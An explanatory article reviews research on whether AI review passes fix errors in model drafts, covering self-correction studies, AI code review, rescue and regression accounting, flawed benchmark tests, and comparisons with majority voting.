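# Drafting and then auditing AI-produced work: whether a review pass fixes errors that the first attempt misses

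## What is a generate-then-audit workflow, and how is its success measured?

In a generate-then-audit workflow, an AI model, usually a large language model (a system trained on text to produce more text), writes a draft. A reviewer then examines the finished draft for errors, and the reviewer or the drafter revises it. The reviewer may be the same model, another model or a person. The alternative is a single attempt from one prompt with no separate audit, although the model may check its own steps while it reasons. An audit takes extra time and computing, so the practical question is whether it yields more correct work than a good single attempt.

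In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of earlier research, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues identify the hypothesis behind the simplest form of the workflow, which is that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. But reviewers make mistakes too, and a mistaken objection can lead someone to make a correct draft wrong.

In software, the audit usually reviews a pull request, which is a change a developer submits for approval before it is added to the project. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that assigns several AI agents to each pull request. The agents search for bugs in parallel, recheck what they find to filter out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The developer gets one overview comment and notes on specific lines, and a human still decides whether to approve the change. In one case, the agents flagged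 a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, though changes like it normally get quick approval. The team fixed it before merging.

Microsoft's Researcher, an agent that compiles reports from the web and a user's work files, offers a review step called Critique, in which Anthropic's Claude reviews a report written by an OpenAI GPT model. According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the reviewing model checks whether the sources are reputable, the report covers the whole request and every key claim has a citation. It then writes an improved version itself, so a mistaken change goes straight into the report, whereas a mistaken comment on a pull request in the code case takes up some of a developer's attention.

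### Detecting, locating and repairing

To improve a faulty draft, a reviewer normally has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these three steps separately on 500 multi-step school arithmetic problems, using three older models. GPT-3.5 noticed 82% of its wrong solutions but repaired only 27% when Li asked it to verify and correct its work. Claude 3 Haiku noticed 10% and repaired 29%. A model can repair more errors than it detects because, when it goes back over a problem, it may solve it again from scratch and sometimes get it right.

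Locating the errors also matters, though less than one might expect. In an experiment from *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model repaired 16.9% of its errors when told only that its answer was wrong, and 19.9% when a purpose-built detector had marked the suspect passages. Li instead used each model's own guess at the faulty step, and the repair rate fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude, which suggests that marking the wrong step may well be worse than marking none. The rate rose for the third model, DeepSeek, but on only 30 errors.

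### Who reviews, and what the reviewer can consult

In self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own draft without outside information. It may do this in the same conversation, where it can still see its earlier reasoning, or in a new session that includes the draft but not the earlier conversation. The reviewer can also be a different model, which may miss different errors because it was trained differently, or a person, who can draw on knowledge of what the work is for.

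Audits also differ in what the reviewer can look at. Some rely only on the reviewer's judgement, while others use outside evidence, meaning information that the draft's author did not have when writing, such as the result of running the code, a source document, or the output of a program that checks proofs. This evidence can settle a question without the reviewer's judgement, as when a program crashes during a test.

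Kamoi and colleagues identify two experimental designs that make an audit look more effective than it is. In one, the experimenters use the correct answers to guide the revision, which nobody can do in real use. In the other, they start from a needlessly weak draft, written from a poor prompt or without tools that the reviewer later gets, so the measured improvement includes repairs that a better first prompt would have made unnecessary.

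### The standard measures

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Share of faulty items that the reviewer passes |
| False rejection rate | Share of correct items that the reviewer rejects |
| Recall | Share of the errors present that the reviewer finds |
| Precision | Share of the reviewer's findings that are real errors |
| Rescue | A revision that turns a wrong result into a right one |
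| Regression | A revision that turns a right result into a wrong one |

An error still present when the work changes hands is an escaped error.

A reviewer can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. False acceptance is counted per item and recall per error, so a reviewer who finds one of three bugs in a file and rejects it has made the right decision but has a recall of one third. A reviewer who rejects everything never commits a false acceptance. A reviewer can also reject faulty work for the wrong reason, and anyone who revised the work based on that reason would fix the wrong thing. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had AI models judge small modules of hardware-design code and then examined the explanations behind 1,309 correct rejections. Overall, 94% named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

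A reviewer can have high precision but low recall. Anthropic states that its engineers mark less than 1% of the code-review findings as incorrect. This suggests that the findings are mostly right, although an unmarked finding isn't necessarily a confirmed one, and it doesn't measure how many bugs the agents missed. Combining missed errors and false alarms into one score can also hide problems. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tracked recall alongside specificity, the share of correct answers that the reviewer leaves alone. The models' verdicts looked reasonably accurate in aggregate, but over repeated rounds the models became worse at recognizing the correct answers still under review.

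### Why final accuracy hides what an audit does

Many evaluations give only the accuracy before and after revision. The difference between those figures is rescues minus regressions, so very different audits can produce the same difference. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) analyzes a result from Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and fell from 191 correct to 183. The audit could have rescued none of the nine wrong answers and broken eight correct ones, or rescued all nine and broken 17.

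Comparing each answer before and after review can reveal many corrections and new errors that the net change in accuracy hides. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked individual answers through self-correction in 29 openly available models. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers both before and after review because it left nearly every answer unchanged. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had only four fewer correct answers after reviewing the same problems, but it had corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points there, an excellent result by the usual measure, but it also changed 19.1% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. A net loss can hide corrections too, as when Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers to yes-or-no reading questions but made 159 correct ones wrong.

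*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested models that corrected their own speech transcripts. Without hearing the audio, the models altered 13% to 32% of the transcripts that contained no errors, compared with 1% to 3% when they could hear it. These changes were not apparent in the overall word error rate on natural recordings. The percentages are rough because they are based on few error-free transcripts and include mere changes of spelling.

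Even reports that count rescues and regressions can be hard to compare, because they use different denominators. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, define the rescue rate as a share of all the answers that changed, while Zhang's recovery rate is a share of the answers that were initially wrong. If an audit changes only two answers in a thousand and corrects both, it scores 100% on Ma and Zhang's measure but close to zero on Zhang's if many answers were initially wrong.

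### The bookkeeping formula

Five quantities determine what an audit does to accuracy. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer flags, and *r* the share of those that revision repairs. Let *f* be the share of correct drafts that the reviewer flags, and *h* the share of those that revision damages. If unflagged drafts stay as they are, then:

**net change in accuracy = e·d·r − (1 − e)·f·h**

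The first term counts rescues and the second counts regressions. Reitich and Zhang both use the same identity with only two rates, one for rescue (*d·r* here) and one for regression (*f·h* here). Splitting each rate into two factors shows where a problem lies, since a reviewer who raises too many false alarms needs a different remedy from a reviser who mishandles valid criticism. Here *r* also includes locating the error. When the model rewrites the draft directly, without a separate verdict, only the two products can be observed.

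To illustrate the formula with hypothetical numbers, suppose a reviewer with *d* = 0.6, *r* = 0.75, *f* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.25 checks 1,000 drafts, 20% of which are wrong. The reviewer flags 120 of the 200 wrong drafts, and revision fixes 90 of them. The reviewer also flags 80 of the 800 correct drafts, and revision introduces errors into 20 of them. Accuracy rises by 7 points, from 80% to 87%.

If the same reviewer checks 4,000 drafts from a better model, one that gets only 5% wrong, there are again 200 wrong drafts and 90 rescues. But revision also breaks 95 of the 3,800 correct drafts, so accuracy falls by about 0.1 point. Break-even is near an error rate of 5.3%. The reviewer therefore helps a weak drafter and slightly harms a strong one. Its precision also drops, from 60% of flags to 24%, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

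Reitich expresses the break-even point as a ratio of the rescue rate to the regression rate. The ratio must be 3 for drafts that are 75% correct and 19 for drafts that are 95% correct. The hypothetical reviewer's ratio is 18 (0.45 to 0.025), slightly too low to break even on drafts that are 95% correct.

In practice, the rates also vary. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by a weaker model, Mistral, and had it solve the same arithmetic problems again, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and lost 114 of its 419 right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and lost 10 of 173 right ones. Both the starting accuracy and the quality of the help differed between the two tests. Measured rates are therefore specific to a combination of drafter, reviewer and task, and applying them to a new drafter is a guess. The formula also treats a rescue and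 a regression as equally important, which may be wrong where a missed error would do serious harm.

### What counts as correct

Every one of these measures needs an answer key, and the usual keys are tests, planted errors and expert verdicts.

Tests are easy to run and consistent, but they can accept incorrect work. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, models try to fix 500 real issues in open-source software, and hidden tests check the results. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), an automated auditor wrote further tests that the original human fixes passed, but 26.8% of the model-written fixes that had passed the whole benchmark suite failed them. Some of those fixes may have been valid alternatives, since a test modelled on one solution can reject another. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the developers of a strengthened test suite for the same benchmark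 found 53 tasks whose new tests were tied to details of the reference solution, and had to revise or remove them.

Original tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. Because the audit selected tasks with frequent failures, this figure overstates the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. However, OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of a successor benchmark in which about 30% of all tasks were broken.

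Such flaws distort an audit's score in both directions. If a loose test passes a faulty draft, a reviewer who correctly objects is marked as making a false rejection, while a reviewer who correctly approves sound work is marked as making a false acceptance if the test is too strict and fails it. Mahmud found that just six mislabelled pairs out of 120 accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed.

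Planting a known number of errors in a document lets researchers measure recall, the share of errors that a review finds. They can't compute it on an ordinary document because nobody knows how many errors it contains. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. The papers also had flaws that nobody had catalogued, so any of the best system's 512 comments that matched no planted error could have been a false alarm or a real discovery. The study therefore couldn't measure precision, the share of comments that identify real errors.

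The experimenter also decides how hard the errors are to find. Litvak's first batch was so easy that the models soon found them all. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection generally rose as the planted errors went from subtle to blatant. A planted error may also not be a real error. Litvak spot-checked the 100 insertions but did not verify every one by hand. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) report a best recall of 71.6% on errors inserted into papers from eight subject areas, a measure that counts every insertion as a real error. If one insertion in ten were harmless, a flawless reviewer would score only 90%.

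Natural errors seem to be harder to catch than planted ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs with 12 models. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which AI models had made while writing code, and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud's plausible explanation is that a planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, found a far larger gap. Their best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests. However, the real changes had a median of 117 lines, against five for the planted ones, and a script had derived the list of real bugs from the eventual fixes, so Mahmud's threefold difference is the better guide to the effect of planting, at least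 for short pieces of code.

Experts can judge things that no test covers, such as whether an argument holds or a source supports a claim, but they disagree. When OpenAI checked 286 suspect tasks in the successor benchmark, a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. Expert time is also scarce, and many studies use a model as the judge instead. Litvak used one to match comments to planted errors, with spot checks. Microsoft used GPT-5.2 to grade the reports in its evaluation of Critique, and the reviewed versions scored 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy. That is a net figure, and it does not capture mistakes that both the reviewer and the judge overlook.

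## Can a model correct its own answer when asked to look again?

Self-correction takes the fewest resources of any kind of audit, but researchers have debated its value since 2023. Whether it helps depends mostly on the task. Models fix many of their errors when they can check an answer against the question itself. On other tasks, a second look often changes little or makes the answers somewhat worse.

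### Early gains and why they shrank

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write an answer, criticize it and then rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 points on average. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Specific feedback helped more than generic feedback when ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

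School mathematics was the exception, with gains of 0 to 0.2 points. The models rarely detected a mistake, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain exceeded five points when the model received outside information about which answers were wrong.

Other work from 2023 also reported large gains on reasoning problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced those gains to the experimenters' use of the answer key. They had stopped the review as soon as an answer was correct, so the review could never spoil a correct answer. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. When the model had to decide for itself which answers to keep, its accuracy fell instead to 38.1%. Accuracy fell less on school mathematics. GPT-3.5 went from 75.9%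 to 75.1% after one review and 74.7% after two. GPT-4 lost four points after its first review, as described above, and fell to 89% after a second.

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its mathematics answers when asked to review them, and that the changes it made spoiled right answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. On everyday-knowledge questions, the wrong options looked somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems could easily push it toward one of them. None of the wordings they tried produced a gain, but some did more harm than others. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points on mathematics when the prompt asked for "any serious problems" and 0.5 when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain.

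Kamoi and colleagues attributed the conflicting results largely to the two design flaws described above, the use of correct answers and needlessly weak drafts. Self-Refine had weak drafts. Some of its prompts for the first answer contained mislabeled examples, while its review prompts were sound. Huang and colleagues showed that in another of its tasks, a clearer first prompt did better than the review. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) also re-examined these tasks and suggested that poor first drafts explained some of the improvement.

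Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown models correcting their own answers through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. They found that models could correct themselves after training on large collections of corrections, or when given reliable outside evidence.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

The exceptions are tasks where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of listing politicians born in New York. The model must recall names that fit to produce the list, but a reviewer can simply check each person's birthplace.

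Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is a purer case. A SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b*", "not *a* or *c*" and "not *b* or not *c*", and the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Twenty variables allow more than a million combinations, but checking any one of them only requires testing each clause in turn. If a draft makes *a*, *b* and *c* all true, the first two clauses hold and the third fails. Making *b* false fixes the third clause without breaking the others.

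Checking fails when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. A model that wrongly states that a politician was born in New York may well repeat the error when it checks its answer. Faulty reasoning can also look convincing on a second reading, and models may be especially bad at detecting errors in their own text.

### Large gains where answers are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on tasks that differ in how easily a model can check its answer. They used:

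- 234 SAT problems
- about 900 questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks
- 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge
- three word games

The reviewing model received only the original task, its own draft and, for BBEH and HLE, a critique it had written. The table lists rescues, then regressions, as percentages of all questions.

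| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.75 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro; 2.5 Pro on HLE) | 3.0 / 0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

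On SAT, the review removed about two thirds of the errors on average and introduced almost no new ones. Mistral went from solving 35% of the problems to 65%, and Gemini Pro from 97% to 100%.

On BBEH and HLE, regressions reached 13.25% of all questions, but the share of correct answers lost was higher. Claude Haiku had answered only 35% of the multiple-choice BBEH questions correctly, so it lost 38% of its correct answers. On HLE it started with 22 correct answers, changed 17 of them to wrong ones and got 22 other questions right. That is a net gain of five, but it looks more like answering the questions afresh than correcting earlier mistakes.

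The word games have no single correct move to check against. Gemini Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.088 to 0.275, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a second look. Claude Haiku got worse at Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. It changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, as if it had been told to change the clue rather than to reconsider it.

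Stav and colleagues tested the role of checking more directly by having two AI judges rate how easy it is to verify an answer to each of 23 kinds of BBEH question. The ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from review. Gains also tended to be larger on questions that needed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.54. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations. But the link between verifiability and gain is loose. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which the judges rated as only moderately easy to verify, and the correlation for individual models ranged from 0.13 to 0.68.

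Part of the SAT gain may come from better instructions. The first prompt told the model to satisfy every clause. The review prompt also told it to go through the clauses one by one and explained how to evaluate each. Stav and colleagues consider this fair because the review adds no facts about the problem, but a first prompt with the same procedure might have prevented some of the errors. They also did not test a single attempt with the same amount of extra computing.

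### No gain on mathematics, and losses on film ratings

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared models with people. Both answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. The five main models were Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, all of which are old by now. The people were crowdworkers with no special expertise.

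One task used 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Each came with a chosen answer, possibly a wrong one, and models and people had to pick which of four lines of reasoning led to it. After review, people's accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the models' changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. Claude is the closest comparison because it started level with the people, at 82.9%. Its accuracy fell to 81.5%.

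The other main task was to read a film review and guess its rating from 1 to 10. Every model's mean squared error rose on the second pass, by 5% to 29%. People's error started higher and fell by 18%, but their revised ratings were still less accurate than the first attempts of four of the five models.

Tao and colleagues also had each model answer again without seeing its draft, and ran both versions ten times. On mathematics, reviewing was no better than starting over for any model, and for Claude it was slightly worse. They therefore describe self-revision as a form of re-generation. Their results include an exception that the paper's summary leaves out. On a third task, about the order of events, Claude scored 54.8% when it reviewed its draft and 53.0% when it started over, a statistically significant gain.

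The prompt probably made the models change their answers too often. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. Tao and colleagues reran the film task with a neutral prompt that asked the models to change a rating only if they found a specific error. The models then revised far fewer ratings, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

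An appendix adds results for two newer models on the mathematics task. After review, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These losses are small, though at least as large as the typical variation between runs, and neither result suggests that newer models benefit from this kind of review.

The models had some ability to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. On mathematics, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On film ratings, where there is little to check, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

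Tao and colleagues then removed the need to detect errors by telling the models whether each mathematics answer was correct. A model that ruled out its wrong answer and guessed among the other three options would be right 33% of the time. Mistral and Llama corrected only 17% of their wrong answers, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. Most of these models did little better than guessing, even when told an answer was wrong. The weaker ones benefited mainly because they stopped changing correct answers.

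False criticism does more harm. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers when told they were wrong. It fixed only about 6% of its wrong answers when given the same message.

### Does self-correction need new information?

Tao and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures. They argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by looking at its own draft, because the draft contains no new information. If *X* is the question, *Y* the right answer and *D* the draft, the argument rests on an identity from information theory:

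**H(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = H(*Y* | *X*)**

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model produced *D* from *X* and some random choices, so anyone who already has *X* learns nothing more about *Y* from *D*.

The identity is correct, but it describes an ideal reasoner who has already worked out everything the question implies. The text of an ordinary mathematics problem determines the answer, so H(*Y* | *X*) is zero before anyone writes a draft. A model that gets the problem wrong may have all the information it needs but have made a mistake in using it, which more computation can fix.

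Models can improve their answers through self-revision without outside information, as results on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems show. The clauses determine which assignments work, and the review adds no facts about the problem. Yet the models solved many more problems after checking their drafts. The draft also saves work, since an assignment that fails one clause may need only a small change.

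A weaker version of the argument holds up better. A film review doesn't determine the exact rating its writer gave, and rereading can't supply what the text leaves out or a fact that the model never learned. The identity limits how good ratings can become but doesn't predict that they will get worse, so the losses must have another cause, such as the pressure to disagree.

Tao and colleagues can't settle the question with their measurements either, because they calculate "information gain" from the change in how often the model answers correctly or, for film ratings, the change in squared error. They acknowledge that this restates the accuracy results in different units.

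### When a correction is only a readable answer

Some apparent gains from review occur without the model changing its answer. A scoring program marks a response wrong if it can't find the answer in the text, which can happen when the model reaches its length limit before stating its conclusion. If the review gives the model room to state it, accuracy rises even though the reasoning had already reached the right answer.

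Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

**change in accuracy = net gain where both answers are readable + correct answers that became readable − correct answers that became unreadable**

Only the first part of the gain can show that the model improved its answer. That part was close to zero for models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Two much larger models gained up to 27.5 points in total, but the first part was exactly zero in all five of their tests. Models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters did change their answers, often for the worse.

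Chen and colleagues checked this by making models state an answer in a fixed format, based on the reasoning they had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the part due to changed answers. In the same experiments, repairing the prompts alone turned an apparent loss from self-correction into an apparent gain.

The same problem may affect Zhang's result for Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 25.5 points on school mathematics from a starting score of only 17.4%. The same model scored 81.6% on a sample from the same set of problems in CorrectBench, a benchmark for comparing correction methods from *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Zhang's first answers were probably far below what the model could do, so much of the gain may be recovery from a poor setup.

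In Zhang's wider results, self-correction lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, but for 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on puzzles about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Those puzzles contain everything needed to check the answer, which may explain why fewer models lost accuracy on them.

CorrectBench's own results look more favourable to self-correction. Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models by 1.1 to 22.1 points on each of the six datasets where Tie and colleagues tried it. Other methods did worse. Reflexion, which normally relies on outside tools, lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of six datasets when run without them.

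The 22.1-point gain warrants caution. It comes from GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions on which the models first scored only 18.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, so something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered the first score. Unreadable answers are a likely cause.

Tie and colleagues also measured rescues and regressions separately. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a mix of right and wrong drafts from several models and had it write and answer its own checking questions. It corrected 40.8% of the wrong drafts and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. By the formula above, a review with those rates helps only if more than about 16% of the drafts are wrong. Claude's own first answers were 88% correct on one of the three datasets. If it reviewed those answers with the rates measured on that dataset, rescues and regressions would almost cancel out.

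This may help explain why models trained for extended reasoning, which already check themselves as they work, gained little overall in CorrectBench. DeepSeek-V3, which the benchmark puts in this group, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most datasets. It also had fewer wrong answers to correct. Prompting models to reason step by step raised their average score on school mathematics by 5.5 points, about as much as the best self-correction method did, but lowered their average score on programming.

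### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

Li reported an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which solved 66% and 70% of the arithmetic problems, corrected 27% and 29% of their errors, as noted above. DeepSeek, which solved 94%, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, or 17%. Because DeepSeek made so few errors, its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates.

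Li's proposed explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors. A slip in arithmetic is easy to catch on a second reading, but a model that has misunderstood the problem is likely to misunderstand it again. In Li's data, calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. This is weak evidence, because the models classified their own errors and the percentages are consistent with only eight or nine errors per model.

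The gap widened when Li allowed up to three rounds of review. GPT-3.5 then corrected 68% of its errors and Claude 61%, compared with 20% for DeepSeek. But Li gave the models only their wrong answers to correct, so these figures don't measure how often repeated review would make right answers wrong.

In Stav and colleagues' results, the pattern depends on the task. On short-answer BBEH questions, Gemini Pro was by far the most accurate model but corrected the smallest share of its errors, 9% compared with 14% to 24% for the others. On SAT the order was nearly reversed. Mistral, the weakest model, corrected half of its errors, while Gemini Pro corrected all seven. The depth of the errors may explain this too. An error on SAT is easy to expose no matter how good the model is, whereas the BBEH errors that a strong model still makes may be ones it can't recognize.

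### Newer models and repeated reviews

Newer models differ widely in how they respond to a request to reconsider. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested three of them on 200 questions, asking "Are you sure?" after each answer. Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected ten and changed nine to wrong. GPT-5.2 corrected six but changed 72 to wrong, which cut its correct answers from 133 to 67. GPT-5.2 lost only about one point in Tao and colleagues' mathematics test, so its response seems to depend heavily on the wording or the task.

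Further rounds of revision tend to add little. In Self-Refine, most of the improvement came in the early rounds. Tao and colleagues tried up to five passes on their mathematics task and found almost no gain after the first revision.

*SciΠvot* (2026) tested five recent models on judgments that arise midway through a research project. Before each review, the models could read more of the project's files but got no feedback on whether their earlier answer was right. The first review repaired 422 errors and introduced 302, which raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. A second review lowered it to 42.3%. In one case, Claude Opus first chose a larger model, then questioned the scoring method and switched to the correct plan. In the second review, it returned to the larger model based on a premise that the project's code contradicted.

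## Does drafting and then auditing beat a better single attempt?

Most of the results so far compare a draft with its own revision. Someone deciding whether to add an audit also needs to know whether the same effort would do more in the first attempt. In a fair test, the first prompt states everything the reviewer will check, and the alternative to the audit can use as much computing as the draft, audit and revision combined, either for one longer attempt or for several independent ones. Few studies meet both conditions. Stav and colleagues, for instance, measured gains on SAT problems without a control that used the same amount of computing.

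### Stating the requirements in the first prompt

Huang and colleagues tested how the first prompt affected results on a writing task from Self-Refine. GPT-3.5 had to write coherent sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, and was scored on the share it included. The original first prompt did not clearly say that every concept had to appear, but the review prompt asked the model to identify missing ones. With these prompts, coverage rose after review from 44.0% to 67.0% in the original experiment, and from 53.0% to 61.1% when Huang and colleagues repeated it.

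They then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts. A single call now covered 81.8% of them, a higher share than seven calls had covered with the vaguer prompt. Reviewing these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. The original gain therefore came largely from the review stating a requirement that the first prompt had not made clear. The same applies to any criterion that fits in a sentence, such as a positive tone or efficient code.

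Even with the clearer prompt, which stated the requirement, the model left out about 18% of the concepts. Better wording may make such slips rarer, but it can't rule them out.

Wording also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Someone has to put the fact in the prompt or give the model a source.

Some errors also arise only when the parts of a work are combined. Two sections of a report may each look sound but give different figures for the same quantity, and a small code change may break a distant part of the program. The person writing the prompt can ask for consistency in general, but can't point out a specific inconsistency before the draft exists. The case for an audit is therefore strongest for slips and inconsistencies, and for missing facts if the reviewer has a source to consult.

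### Spending the same computing on more attempts

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, one for the draft and two for each round of criticism and rewriting. The simplest other use of seven calls is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers the question seven times and the most frequent answer is kept. It works when the correct samples agree and the wrong ones differ from one another. For example, if three of eight samples are right and the other five give five different wrong answers, the right answer wins with three votes.

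Huang and colleagues found that multi-agent debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than majority voting with the same number of responses. In debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The researchers ran three copies of GPT-3.5 on 1,319 school mathematics problems. A single answer per problem was 76.7% accurate. Debate reached 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while voting reached 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine.

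Matching the number of responses is only one way to equalize the resources two methods use. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison could match: reasoning text, total text, money, waiting time, independent samples and the use of outside tools. No comparison can match all six at once, so the paper proposes a one-sided rule. If a simpler method does at least as well as an elaborate one while using no more of the chosen resources, the elaborate method has shown no benefit. The elaborate method shows a benefit only if it beats a simpler method that used at least as much of those resources.

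He then examined nine published studies of systems in which several model instances work together. The systems beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when they were compared with several samples instead of one. In one study, which covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single attempt and 71.5% for a debate among five instances. A vote over the five answers the instances gave before debating scored 74.7%, without the extra computation the debate required.

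Most of these systems are debates, which only partly resemble an audit of one draft. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested self-review more directly by running Self-Refine and other methods on three small Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). He counted every token (a word or word fragment) each method generated, including criticism, and compared the method with majority voting that used the same number of tokens. The table gives accuracy on 150 questions per benchmark.

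| Model and task | Single attempt | Self-Refine | Voting at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school mathematics | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, competition mathematics | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, school mathematics | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, competition mathematics | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, school mathematics | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, competition mathematics | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

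Self-Refine generated about five to six times as many tokens as a single attempt and never scored higher. In most rows it didn't lower accuracy overall either, so voting beat it mainly because extra votes raised accuracy. Three of the six gaps between Self-Refine and voting remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Mirzaei compared all the methods with voting, making 36 comparisons. The method was reliably better than voting in none of them and reliably worse in ten, and the other 26 were inconclusive. With 150 questions, the experiment could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points, so it could have missed small benefits. His token count also favours reviews, because it leaves out the tokens used to reread earlier drafts.

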